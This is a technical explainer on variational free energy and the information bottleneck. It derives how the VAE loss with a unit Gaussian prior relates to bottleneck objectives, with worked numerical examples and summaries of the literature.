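# Variational free energy with a unit Gaussian prior, read as an information bottleneck

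## What are variational free energy and the information bottleneck?

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. One turns an input, such as an image, into a short random code, and the other reconstructs the input from that code. The training loss adds a prediction error to a penalty that keeps the code close to a standard normal distribution, the "unit Gaussian". This loss is called variational free energy in physics and neuroscience, and the negative of a variational lower bound in statistics. The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for compressing an input as far as possible while keeping whatever helps to predict some target.

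Researchers often say that training on the variational bound with a unit Gaussian prior is a special case of the information bottleneck. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) describes the variational autoencoder as a special case of an unsupervised version of its bottleneck method. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes the claim for a model of behaviour, and *A compressed code for memory discrimination* (2025) also makes the claim. Checking it requires comparing two formulas, both built from entropy, KL divergence and mutual information.

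### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a random variable is the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the outcome that occurs. It measures how uncertain the outcome is beforehand. A fair coin has entropy ln 2, about 0.693. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has entropy 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.325. These are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one nat is about 1.443 bits, so the fair coin has exactly one bit of entropy and the biased coin about 0.469.

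The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(p || r) = average, under p, of log( p(x) / r(x) )

The KL divergence is the average extra message length per outcome when outcomes come from p but the code is designed for r. If p is the biased coin and r is the fair coin, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.368 nats. Swapping the coins gives about 0.511 nats, so KL is not symmetric. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

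Mutual information, I(X;Z), is the KL divergence from the product of the separate distributions of X and Z to their joint distribution. It equals the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of the other. Suppose X is a fair coin and Z is a report of the result that is wrong one time in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty about X from 0.693 nats to 0.325, so I(X;Z) is 0.368 nats. This matches the earlier KL figure because mutual information is also the average over x of KL(p(z|x) || p(z)), and here every p(z|x) is a biased coin while p(z) is a fair one.

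For continuous variables, we use densities instead of probabilities. A density can exceed one, so an entropy, or any other average of −log density, can be negative, although KL divergence and mutual information are still never negative.

### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) assumes that data are generated in two steps. A hidden vector z, called the latent, is drawn from a fixed prior distribution r(z), and then an observation x is drawn from a distribution that depends on z. In the paper's main example, the prior is N(0, I), so the coordinates of z are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the prior has no parameters to learn. A neural network called the decoder provides the distribution of x for each z, written d(x|z). This distribution is Gaussian for real-valued data. For black-and-white images, it gives each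 pixel a probability of being on.

Ideally, we would choose the decoder that makes the observed data most probable. But the probability of an observation is p(x) = ∫ r(z) d(x|z) dz, and we cannot compute this integral exactly when the decoder is a neural network. Nor can we exactly compute the posterior p(z|x), the distribution of latents that could have produced a given x. Kingma and Welling therefore added the encoder q(z|x), a network trained to approximate the posterior. For each input, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ in every latent dimension.

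A training step then runs as follows. The encoder computes μ and σ from x. The program draws a noise vector ε from N(0, I) and sets

z = μ + σε

coordinate by coordinate. The decoder turns z into a distribution over x, the program evaluates the loss, and gradients flow back through both networks. The odd-looking way of sampling is there for the gradients. Drawing z directly from q(z|x) would put a random step between the encoder's weights and the loss, and Kingma and Welling rejected the usual gradient estimator for that situation because its variance is too high. Once all the randomness sits in ε, which does not depend on any weight, z is an ordinary differentiable function of μ and σ. They found that one draw per input was enough with batches of about 100 inputs.

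### The lower bound, distortion and rate

The loss follows from a short calculation. Multiply and divide by the encoder's density inside the integral:

log p(x) = log ∫ q(z|x) · [ r(z) d(x|z) / q(z|x) ] dz

The integral is now an average over latents from the encoder. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm curve bends downwards. (The numbers 1 and 4 average 2.5, whose logarithm is 0.916, while their logarithms average only 0.693.) Moving the logarithm inside gives

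log p(x) ≥ E_q( log d(x|z) ) − KL( q(z|x) || r(z) )

where E_q stands for the average over z from q(z|x). The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The gap between its two sides is exactly KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x)), so the bound is tight when the encoder matches the true posterior and loose to the degree that it does not.

Reverse the sign, average over the data, and the result is a loss with two terms, which Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, named distortion and rate:

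D = average of −log d(x|z)

R = average of KL( q(z|x) || r(z) )

Distortion is the reconstruction error. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance, it is the squared error, up to a scale factor and a constant. Rate is the average extra code length from coding the encoder's samples with a code optimized for the prior instead of for the encoder's distribution. When the encoder is Gaussian and the prior is N(0, I), the rate for one input is the sum over latent dimensions of ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). A dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 contributes 0.818 nats, and one with μ = 0 and σ = 1 contributes nothing.

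A toy case shows how the two terms trade against each other. Let the latent be a single binary digit with prior probability one half for each value. Let the decoder give the observed x a probability of 0.9 if z = 1 and 0.1 if z = 0. Then p(x) = 0.5 and −log p(x) = 0.693 nats, and the true posterior puts probability 0.9 on z = 1. Three possible encoders give these values, in nats:

| Encoder's probability for z = 1 | Distortion | Rate | Sum | Gap above 0.693 |
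|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.127 | 0.637 | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The encoder that ignores x has zero rate but high distortion. The overconfident encoder at 0.99 has the lowest distortion of the three, but its rate outweighs that gain. Only the true posterior brings the sum of rate and distortion down to −log p(x).

### Why the loss is a free energy

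The loss for one input can also be written as the average energy under the encoder minus the entropy of the encoder's distribution, where the energy of x and z is their negative joint log-probability, −log( r(z) d(x|z) ). This matches the Helmholtz free energy in physics, which is average energy minus temperature times entropy, with the temperature set to one. For the encoder at 0.9 in the table, the average energy is 1.018 nats and the entropy is 0.325 nats, so the loss is again 0.693 nats.

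Hinton and Zemel made this connection two decades before the variational autoencoder, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (1993). They wanted to minimise the information needed to describe a code vector together with the reconstruction error, and found that codes are best chosen at random from a Boltzmann distribution, which in physics describes a system in thermal equilibrium. In *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014), Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra developed much the same method as Kingma and Welling at the same time, and called their objective the free energy. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) identifies the inequality with Gibbs' inequality in physics, by which a variational free energy is never below the true free energy, here −log p(x).

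Authors differ on the sign of free energy. Some, like the statistician Matthew Beal, write F for the lower bound and maximise it. *Derivation of the Variational Bayes Equations* (2019) reverses every sign to convert Beal's notation to that of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Below, free energy always means D + R, which is to be minimised.

Neuroscientists use different names for the two terms. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both serve to keep an organism's sensations close to what its internal model predicts. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, a mathematical review by Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), writes free energy as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the KL divergence between the beliefs after an observation and the prior beliefs, so it plays the part of the rate. Accuracy is the average log-probability of the observation under those updated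 beliefs, so it is minus the distortion. Surprise is the name for −log p(x). The review also gives a warning that applies equally to autoencoders. Away from the optimum, we generally can't tell how far the free energy lies above the surprise, because that would require the intractable posterior.

### The information bottleneck

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) starts from a weakness in rate–distortion theory, Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression. The theory gives the smallest number of bits per message for a tolerated average distortion, but someone must first choose how to measure distortion, and that choice determines which features of the signal matter. In the paper's example, speech, a transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so a recording can be compressed enormously if only the words matter. But no one knows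 how to define a distortion measure on sound waves that ignores exactly those features the words don't depend on.

To fix this, they introduced a second variable, Y, and defined relevance as information about Y. The words are relevant if Y is the transcript, and the voice is relevant if Y is the speaker's identity. The compressed code Z depends on X alone, so the three variables form a Markov chain Y–X–Z, which means that once x is known, the target y gives no further information about z. By the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing the input cannot add information about the target.

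If the only aim were a code that is informative about Y, copying the input would do. Alemi and colleagues, in their 2016 paper, therefore put a ceiling on I(Z;X) and maximised I(Z;Y) beneath it. A Lagrange multiplier β, a weight that stands in for the ceiling, turns this into a single objective:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

Let X be a whole number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and let Y be whether X is odd or even. A code that copies X carries 3 bits about X and 1 bit about Y, so at β = 0.1 it scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A code that records only whether X is odd or even carries 1 bit about each and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A constant code scores 0.

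The odd-or-even code is a minimal sufficient statistic of X for predicting Y. It is sufficient because it keeps all the information X has about Y, and minimal because no other sufficient code keeps less information about X. According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), the bottleneck was introduced because most distributions lack an exact minimal sufficient statistic. A finite set of inputs always has one, obtained by grouping the inputs by their distribution p(y|x), but in real data it compresses very little. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) proves that two inputs can share a code without loss only if these distributions are identical, which they hardly ever are in real data. The bottleneck allows the code to lose a little information about Y where doing so removes a lot of information about X.

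Tishby and colleagues also found the form of the best encoder. In the notation used here it satisfies

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) · exp( −KL( p(y|x) || p(y|z) ) / β )

so an input tends to go to codes whose predictions about Y resemble its own. The KL divergence in the exponent acts as a distortion measure, though nobody put it there by hand. Its average equals I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), the information about the target that the code has lost, and the bottleneck is therefore a rate–distortion problem in which the data determine the distortion. The solution is only implicit, since p(z) and p(y|z) on the right both depend on the encoder on the left. Tishby and colleagues solved the equations by iterating them in turn, with the joint distribution of X and Y known and all variables finite. Jointly Gaussian variables are the other case in which the calculation is easy. For images and deep networks the mutual informations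 are out of reach, and this is the obstacle that led Alemi and colleagues to variational bounds.

### Two conventions for β

Papers differ on which term of the trade-off β multiplies. Tishby and colleagues put it on the prediction term and minimised I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y). At β = 0 their encoder maps every input to a single point, and as β grows without limit the code becomes arbitrarily detailed. Alemi and colleagues put β on the compression term instead, which *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) lists among the differences between bottleneck objectives. The two problems have the same solutions, because dividing Tishby's objective by its β and changing the sign gives Alemi's, with a weight of 1/β on the compression term. The β of 0.001 at which Alemi and colleagues reported their lowest error on handwritten digits would be 1,000 in Tishby's notation.

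Papers still use both conventions. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) and *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* multiply the prediction term by β, while *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) multiplies the compression term. From here on, β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β means more compression. This matches the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with the loss D + βR, which reduces to the ordinary variational autoencoder when β = 1.

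### Two starting points

Both objectives trade off prediction against compression, but they take different things as given. A variational autoencoder starts with a generative model of the data. The prior and the decoder define a joint distribution by drawing z from the prior and then x from the decoder given z. The encoder is needed only because the model's posterior is intractable, and we judge it by how closely it approximates that posterior.

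The information bottleneck takes the joint distribution of inputs X and targets Y as given, and only the encoder is chosen. The distribution of codes p(z) is the average of the encoder's output over the inputs, and the best predictor p(y|z) follows from the encoder by Bayes' rule. Tishby and colleagues stressed in a footnote that the chain Y–X–Z is not a modelling assumption and that the code is not a hidden variable in a model of the data. In such a model the chain would be X–Z–Y, with X and Y independent given z. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) observes that the neural-network version has both chains, Y–X–Z by assumption and X–Z–Y by construction, since its decoder predicts the target from z alone.

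If we could compute p(z|x) exactly and efficiently, we could therefore train the autoencoder's generative model without an encoder network. The original bottleneck, however, optimises only the encoder.

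## How does the free-energy loss become an information bottleneck loss?

In the bottleneck objective, I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X), the data and the encoder together fix two further distributions. One is the distribution of latents across the dataset, called the aggregate posterior:

q(z) = ∫ p(x) q(z|x) dx

The other is the best possible prediction of the target from a latent:

p(y|z) = ∫ p(y|x) q(z|x) p(x) dx / q(z)

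Both integrals run over every possible input, so we cannot evaluate either one for images. In 2016 Alemi and colleagues therefore replaced p(y|z) with a decoder network d(y|z), and q(z) with a simple distribution r(z). These substitutes are inexact, but because KL divergence is never negative, we know the direction of the error each one causes.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

The information that the latent carries about the target is

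I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + average of log p(y|z)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the target. For any latent z, KL( p(y|z) || d(y|z) ) ≥ 0, which means that log p(y|z) is on average at least as large as log d(y|z). Hence

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log d(y|z) = H(Y) − D

We can easily estimate the average by drawing a pair (x, y) from the data, drawing z from q(z|x), and evaluating the decoder at y. This works because the latent depends only on the input, so we never need p(y|z).

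Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so that H(Y) = ln 10 = 2.303 nats, and a classifier given only the latent has an average loss of 0.2 nats. The latent must then carry at least 2.1 nats about the class. We learn much less if the classifier is bad, since the information may be missing from the latent or the classifier may have failed to extract it.

The compression term works the other way round. The information that the latent carries about the input is

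I(Z;X) = average of log( q(z|x) / q(z) )

Since KL( q(z) || r(z) ) ≥ 0, log q(z) is on average at least as large as log r(z). Dividing by r(z) instead of q(z) can therefore only raise the average:

I(Z;X) ≤ average of log( q(z|x) / r(z) ) = R

Subtracting β times the upper bound from the lower bound gives, for any β ≥ 0,

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) ≥ H(Y) − (D + βR)

No choice of encoder, decoder or r(z) changes H(Y), so lowering D + βR raises a guaranteed minimum for the bottleneck objective. With N training pairs, the loss is

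(1/N) Σₙ [ average over z from q(z|xₙ) of −log d(yₙ|z) + β KL( q(z|xₙ) || r(z) ) ]

and we can train it with the sampling step z = μ + σε from the variational autoencoder.

The bound holds for any r(z). For their experiments on classifying handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues set r(z) to the unit Gaussian N(0, I), which gives the KL term a closed formula when the encoder is also Gaussian. They suggest richer choices of r(z) for future work. If the KL term has no closed formula, we can estimate it from samples.

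When the target Y is continuous, one inequality in the paper can fail. Alemi and colleagues drop H(Y) from the lower bound on I(Z;Y) and keep the inequality sign, which is only guaranteed to be valid when H(Y) is not negative, as with class labels. Training is unaffected because H(Y) is a constant. Suppose that Y is uniform between 0 and 0.1 and that Z is noise independent of Y. The density of Y is 10, so a decoder that always outputs this density has an average log-density of 2.303, although I(Z;Y) is zero. Adding back H(Y), which is −2.303 here, gives a valid bound of zero. Alemi and colleagues avoid the problem in *Fixing a Broken ELBO* by dividing a continuous input into arbitrarily fine bins, and Alemi and Fischer (2018) avoid it in *TherML* by measuring densities relative to a chosen reference.

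### The exact identity

An inequality doesn't tell us how far the loss is from the bottleneck objective. For that we can keep the terms that the bounds throw away. For any target Y, any encoder, any decoder and any prior,

D + βR = H(Y) − I(Z;Y) + β I(Z;X) + decoder mismatch + β × prior mismatch

The decoder mismatch is the average over latents of KL( p(y|z) || d(y|z) ), and the prior mismatch is KL( q(z) || r(z) ).

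The proof takes two lines. In the distortion, multiply and divide by p(y|z) inside the logarithm:

D = average of −log p(y|z) + average of log( p(y|z) / d(y|z) )

The first average is H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the target that remains once we know the latent, and this equals H(Y) − I(Z;Y). The second is the decoder mismatch. In the rate, multiply and divide by q(z):

R = average of log( q(z|x) / q(z) ) + average of log( q(z) / r(z) )

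The first average is I(Z;X) and the second is the prior mismatch. Multiplying R by β and adding D gives the identity.

Both halves are in the literature. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* proves the decoder half for classification. *Information bottleneck through variational glasses* (Voloshynovskiy, Kondah and colleagues, 2019) and *The Diffusion Encoder* (Premkumar and Lucioni, 2026) derive the prior half. Premkumar and Lucioni conclude that the loss realises the bottleneck "up to this additional KL term", which is correct if the decoder is exact. Otherwise there are two additional KL terms.

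The earlier example, in which X is a whole number from 1 to 8 and Y is whether X is odd or even, shows how large the terms are. This time the encoder outputs one binary digit, which gives the correct parity with probability 0.9. The decoder is underconfident and assigns only probability 0.8 to the parity that the digit indicates. The prior puts probability 0.75 on one value of the digit and 0.25 on the other, although the encoder uses both equally often. With β = 0.1, the terms are as follows.

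| Term | Nats |
|---|---|
| H(Y) | 0.693 |
| −I(Z;Y) | −0.368 |
| β I(Z;X) | 0.037 |
| Decoder mismatch | 0.037 |
| β × prior mismatch | 0.014 |
| Sum, equal to D + βR | 0.413 |

The bottleneck objective for this encoder is 0.368 − 0.037 = 0.331, but the bound guarantees only 0.693 − 0.413 = 0.280. The difference of 0.051 is the sum of the last two terms, which come from the decoder and the prior. We could remove both terms without changing the encoder by raising the decoder's confidence to 0.9 and making the prior even.

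The decoder mismatch is zero only when d(y|z) equals p(y|z) for every latent the encoder produces, and the prior mismatch is zero only when r(z) equals the aggregate posterior. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi and colleagues reach the same two conditions by finding the decoder and prior that minimise the loss for a fixed encoder. If we could optimise both without restriction, the loss would equal the constant H(Y) minus the bottleneck objective.

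A unit Gaussian prior has no parameters to adjust, so only the encoder can reduce the prior mismatch, by moving its latents. The free-energy loss can therefore differ between codes that have the same information bottleneck loss. For example, doubling every coordinate of a latent changes the rate, but it changes neither mutual information because we can undo the doubling.

Chalk, Marre and Tkacik (2016), in *Relevant sparse codes with variational information bottleneck*, derived the same lower bound independently, and trained their models by alternation. One step improves the decoder and r(z) for the current encoder, and the next improves the encoder while holding the other two fixed. The best encoder in the second step has a simple form. For one input x, its cost is the average of −log d(y|z) plus β KL( q(z|x) || r(z) ), and the distribution that minimises this is

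q(z|x) ∝ r(z) · exp( −KL( p(y|x) || d(y|z) ) / β )

This is Tishby and colleagues' formula for the optimal encoder, with r(z) and d(y|z) in place of the exact distributions. Chalk and colleagues point out that using the exact distributions in the first step makes the alternation identical to Tishby's algorithm.

They also see an advantage in a decoder too simple to be exact. Information can be present in a code but hard to extract, and training with a linear decoder favours codes from which linear regression can recover the target. For r(z) they chose a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. They built small image patches by adding three randomly placed bars together, added noise, and trained linear encoders to preserve information about the clean patches. The model recovered the individual bars with the Student-t r(z) but not with a Gaussian one. The Gaussian version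 is exact when all the variables are jointly Gaussian, so the difference arises because the data are not Gaussian. The choice of r(z) therefore affects which features a model learns, as well as how tight the bound is.

### The input as its own target

We can get from this loss to the variational autoencoder by making the input the target, as Achille and Soatto (2016) do in *Information Dropout*. They start with the loss H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z), approximate both terms with networks, set Y = X, and obtain the autoencoder's loss at β = 1. They do not address the prior mismatch, which is that the second distribution in the KL term is the actual distribution of latents in their bottleneck loss but a fixed prior in the autoencoder's loss.

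Achille and Soatto support the link with an experiment. They trained one autoencoder with the usual Gaussian latents and another with their own noise, which multiplies the latents instead of adding to them. Across three network sizes, the variational lower bound on test data was between −99.0 and −98.7 with Gaussian latents and between −100.0 and −99.1 with multiplicative noise. This shows only that the two kinds of noise work about equally well. Achille and Soatto take it as confirmation that the variational autoencoder is a special case of their method, but the case for the link rests on the algebra.

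Setting Y = X in the bottleneck objective itself gives I(Z;X) − β I(Z;X), which rewards and penalises the same quantity. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues write down a trade-off of this form for unlabelled data. In the appendix that connects their method to autoencoders, Alemi and colleagues choose a different penalty. They number the data points from 1 to N and limit what the latent reveals about the number i of the data point:

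maximise I(Z;X) − β I(Z;i)

They compare this with an earlier information-theoretic objective for clustering. The aim is a latent that contains a lot of information about an image's content and little about which image in the dataset it is.

The derivation uses the same two bounds. Each index is equally likely, so p(i) = 1/N. Given i, the input is certain to be xᵢ, so the distribution of latents given i is the encoder's output for that input, q(z|xᵢ). The penalty is therefore

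I(Z;i) = (1/N) Σᵢ KL( q(z|xᵢ) || q(z) ) ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ KL( q(z|xᵢ) || r(z) )

and the right-hand side is the rate. For the first term, a decoder d(x|z) gives I(Z;X) ≥ H(X) − D as before. Together the two bounds yield the loss D + βR with the input as the target, which is the loss of a β-VAE, and of an ordinary variational autoencoder when β = 1. The paper's equation 29 states the combined result with ≤, but subtracting β times an upper bound from a lower bound gives a lower bound, so the sign should be ≥, as it is in the paper's own inequality for labelled data.

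On a fixed dataset, I(Z;i) and I(Z;X) are equal, even if the dataset contains duplicates, because i determines xᵢ and the latent depends on i only through xᵢ. They can differ only if I(Z;X) refers to the whole population from which the dataset came. In that case I(Z;i) is still at most log N, but I(Z;X) can be larger. The appendix writes the first term as an integral over the data distribution and the second as a sum over the dataset, but in training both are averages over the same N points. Using the index therefore leads to the right loss but does not supply a separate target, and when Y = X, the equality reduces the trade-off to (1 − β) I(Z;X).

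The limit of log N also shows how much more information an autoencoder may have to store than a classifier. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues treat unlabelled data as labelled data in which every data point is its own class. A latent needs at least log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits to distinguish 60,000 images of digits, compared with about 3.3 bits to distinguish the ten digits.

The rate can be far above log N, because it includes the prior mismatch. Alemi and colleagues put the information between image and latent at over 10,000 bits for a classifier trained with β = 0 on about a million photographs. Identifying one photograph in a set of that size takes only about 20 bits, so their figure makes sense as an upper bound on the information but not as the information itself. With β = 0, nothing in the training kept that bound low.

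### Which distributions are exact?

Both derivations give the same loss, but they differ in which parts of it are approximations, as Alemi and colleagues note at the end of their appendix.

| | Variational autoencoder | Information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at the start | Prior r(z) and decoder d(x\|z) | Encoder q(z\|x), with the data given |
| Follows by Bayes' rule | Posterior over latents for each input | Aggregate posterior q(z) and best decoder p(x\|z) |
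| Approximation | Encoder | Decoder and prior |

In the information bottleneck, the encoder defines the code rather than approximating a posterior, so any approximation error comes from the decoder or the prior.

We can see the two accounts in the algebra. The encoder applied to the data gives one joint distribution over inputs and latents, p(x) q(z|x). The prior and the decoder give another, r(z) d(x|z). At β = 1, the loss is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence between the two:

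D + R = H(X) + KL( p(x) q(z|x) || r(z) d(x|z) )

We can split this divergence in two ways that give the same total. Splitting it by x first and then by z given x gives the error of the generative model on the data plus the error of the encoder as an approximate posterior. Splitting it by z first and then by x given z gives the prior mismatch plus the decoder mismatch.

The introduction's example had a binary latent, two equally common observations, a decoder at 0.9 and an overconfident encoder at 0.99. Its loss was 0.071 nats above H(X). In the autoencoder reading, that gap is the encoder's error, but in the bottleneck reading a latent really does match its observation 99 times in 100, so the gap measures how underconfident the decoder is.

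The accounts also lead to different fixes. Lowering the encoder's probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.693, and so does raising the decoder's to 0.99. But the rate is 0.368 nats after the first fix and 0.637 nats after the second, so two models with the same loss can store very different amounts of information.

The phrase "the mutual information between input and latent" is ambiguous for the same reason. Before either repair, it is 0.637 nats if we encode data and 0.368 nats if we generate observations from the prior and the decoder. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi and colleagues call these the representational and the generative mutual information, and derive upper and lower bounds for each. In their early experiments, the bounds on the generative mutual information tended to be loose for models trained with β away from 1. The bottleneck uses the representational mutual information.

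The variational autoencoder's loss is a special case of D + βR. If we set the target to the input, β to 1 and r(z) to N(0, I), every term and every gradient is the same. But a trained autoencoder doesn't necessarily solve the problem that Tishby and colleagues posed. Their objective contains no decoder and no prior, and D + βR matches it only when both mismatches are zero. Alemi and colleagues claim only that the autoencoder is a special case of their own variational method, which is more careful than many later versions of the claim.

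Alemi and Fischer give a formal account of the exchange of roles. In "world P", which we have, data come from an unknown source and an encoder turns them into latents. In "world Q", which we would like to have, a latent generates both the input and its label, and explains all the correlation between them. They measure how far apart the worlds are by the smallest KL divergence from the first to any distribution with the structure of the second. Bounding the terms of that divergence leads to a loss with four parts:

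R + δD + γC + σS

Here D is the error in reconstructing the input, C is the error in predicting the label, and S limits how much the encoder's weights can store about the training set. With δ = 1 and the other two coefficients at zero, the loss is that of the variational autoencoder. With only γ above zero, it is that of the 2016 bottleneck classifier, with β = 1/γ. In this scheme, neither of these two losses is a special case of the other.

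Whether we read the loss as fitting a generative model or as a bottleneck matters when the encoder is restricted. Premkumar and Lucioni generated data by drawing z from a standard normal distribution and adding noise to z². A large x could have come from a latent near √x or one near −√x, so the true posterior has two peaks, and a Gaussian encoder can't reproduce it. They trained such an encoder together with a decoder that could represent z² perfectly. The decoder became mostly linear instead, because a linear decoder has a Gaussian posterior, which the encoder can match. If the aim is a generative model of the data, inference has failed and made the decoder worse. If the aim is a bottleneck, the single-peaked encoder is a valid code, judged by how much it keeps about x for the amount of information it uses.

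The accounts also differ over β. Achille and Soatto note that Bayesian theory prescribes β = 1, while the bottleneck lets the designer choose it. This is because the two accounts bound different quantities. H(Y) − (D + βR) is a lower bound on the bottleneck objective for every β ≥ 0, because the objective also contains β. The probability that the generative model gives to the data doesn't depend on β. Since the rate is never negative, D + βR is still an upper bound on the average negative log-probability of the data when β is above 1, although a looser one. When β is below 1, D + βR can fall below that average. In the binary example with encoder and decoder both at 0.9, β = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.509 nats, while the average negative log-probability is 0.693 nats.

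The best encoder changes with β too. When the target is the input, the formula for it becomes

q(z|x) ∝ r(z) · d(x|z)^(1/β)

which, as Premkumar and Lucioni observe, is the model's true posterior at β = 1. At β = 2 the decoder's probabilities enter only through their square roots. With the decoder at 0.9, the best encoder then gives the matching latent a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.9. As a posterior this is wrong, but it is the best code for that decoder and prior when information costs twice as much.

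## What does the unit Gaussian prior contribute?

The link between free energy and the information bottleneck doesn't require a Gaussian prior, because the bound on I(X;Z) holds for any r(z). *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses a prior that is stable and easy to interpret but isn't expected to match the aggregate posterior exactly. The unit Gaussian is the same kind of choice. It makes the rate easy to compute and fixes the scale of the latent, but it adds a penalty that the bottleneck objective doesn't contain.

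### A closed formula and a fixed scale

In one latent dimension, with z = μ + σε, the log-ratio of the encoder's density to the prior's is

log q(z|x) − log r(z) = −ln σ − ½ε² + ½z²

The average of ε² is 1 and the average of z² is μ² + σ². Both distributions treat the dimensions as independent, so the averages add up to the formula from the introduction:

KL( q(z|x) || N(0, I) ) = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ² )

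Training therefore needs no samples to compute this term. Its gradient is μ with respect to the mean and σ − 1/σ with respect to the standard deviation. The penalty therefore pulls each mean towards 0 in proportion to its distance from 0, and each σ towards 1, very strongly when σ is small. Other priors usually lack a closed-form expression for this term. In *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders*, Biroli, Welling and Vitelli (2026) trained autoencoders on simulated magnets with a learned, non-Gaussian prior, so they had to estimate the term from sampled latents.

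The prior's fixed scale matters because noise limits information only relative to the spread of the means. Without a penalty on that spread, an encoder with σ = 1 could make its noise negligible by placing the means thousands of units apart. The prior discourages this by adding a penalty of ½μ² to the free energy.

We can fix the scale of either the prior or the noise, and the choice is a convention. Fyffe (2019), in *There and Back Again*, found that the best variance for a Gaussian prior centred on zero is, in each dimension, the average of μ² + σ² over the data. Fyffe also proposed a "floating prior", which fixes the noise at a constant such as σ = 1 and lets the prior's variance follow the means in each batch.

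### Each dimension as a noisy channel

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) describes each latent dimension as a communication channel with Gaussian noise. The encoder's mean is the signal, and σε is the noise. If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, the channel carries no information and the rate is zero. To carry information, the means must differ between inputs or the noise must shrink, and both raise the penalty.

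The amount of information has a simple form if the latents in a dimension, taken over the whole dataset, follow N(0, 1) exactly. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance σ² is ½ ln(2πeσ²), so subtracting the average entropy of the noise from the entropy of N(0, 1) gives

information in one dimension = average of −½ ln σ²

*λ-VAE* (2026) approximates the rate of each dimension as ln(1/σ) nats. A dimension with σ = 0.5 carries 0.693 nats, or one bit, and halving σ adds another bit. Biroli and colleagues give a geometric version for d dimensions with small noise, where the rate is about d ln(1/σ), the logarithm of the number of balls of radius σ that fit into the region the prior covers. Ten dimensions with σ = 0.1 give about 23 nats.

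The same total rate can be divided among the dimensions in different ways. Two dimensions with σ = 0.5 carry 0.693 nats each, while a pair with σ = 0.25 and σ = 1 carries 1.386 nats in the first dimension and none in the second. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) shows that the rate doesn't determine which division appears, and that the choice of distortion can influence it.

### Why the rate is not a measurement of information

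Let x be N(0, 1) and let z = ax + noise of variance σ². The encoder's mean is ax, so the average of μ² is a², and

R = ½ ( a² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² )

I(X;Z) = ½ ln( 1 + a²/σ² )

Starting from a² = 0.75 and σ² = 0.25, we can halve or double z, noise included:

| Scale of z | a² | σ² | Information (nats) | Prior mismatch (nats) | Rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.693 | 0.318 | 1.011 |
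| Original | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Double | 3 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.807 | 1.5 |

These are the same code in three different units, so they carry the same information, but the rate more than doubles between the second row and the third. Fyffe's formula gives a prior variance of 3 + 1 = 4 for the doubled code, and with that prior the rate is 0.693 again. The shortcut −½ ln σ² also fails when the scale is wrong, giving zero for the doubled code and 1.386 for the halved one.

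A code can have a positive rate even when it carries no information about the input. If the encoder outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for every input, the rate is 0.818 nats, all of it mismatch. Training would normally remove this mismatch, because the decoder can adapt to shifted and rescaled latents. Other kinds, such as gaps between clusters, are harder to remove. A reported rate of 20 nats therefore means only that the latent carries at most 20 nats about the input.

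### How large is the mismatch in trained models?

Hoffman and Johnson (2016) measured both parts of the rate in ordinary variational autoencoders. They used 60,000 handwritten digits with pixels that are either black or white, and networks with two hidden layers of 500 units. They computed the rate from the closed formula, estimated the mismatch by sampling, and subtracted to get the mutual information. In nats per image, they found:

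| Latent dimensions | Free energy | Rate | Mutual information | Prior mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 129.63 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 88.95 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 87.45 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

With two dimensions, the rate is a good estimate of the information, but with 20 it is almost twice as large. Going from 10 dimensions to 20 raises the rate by about one nat but doesn't raise the estimated information.

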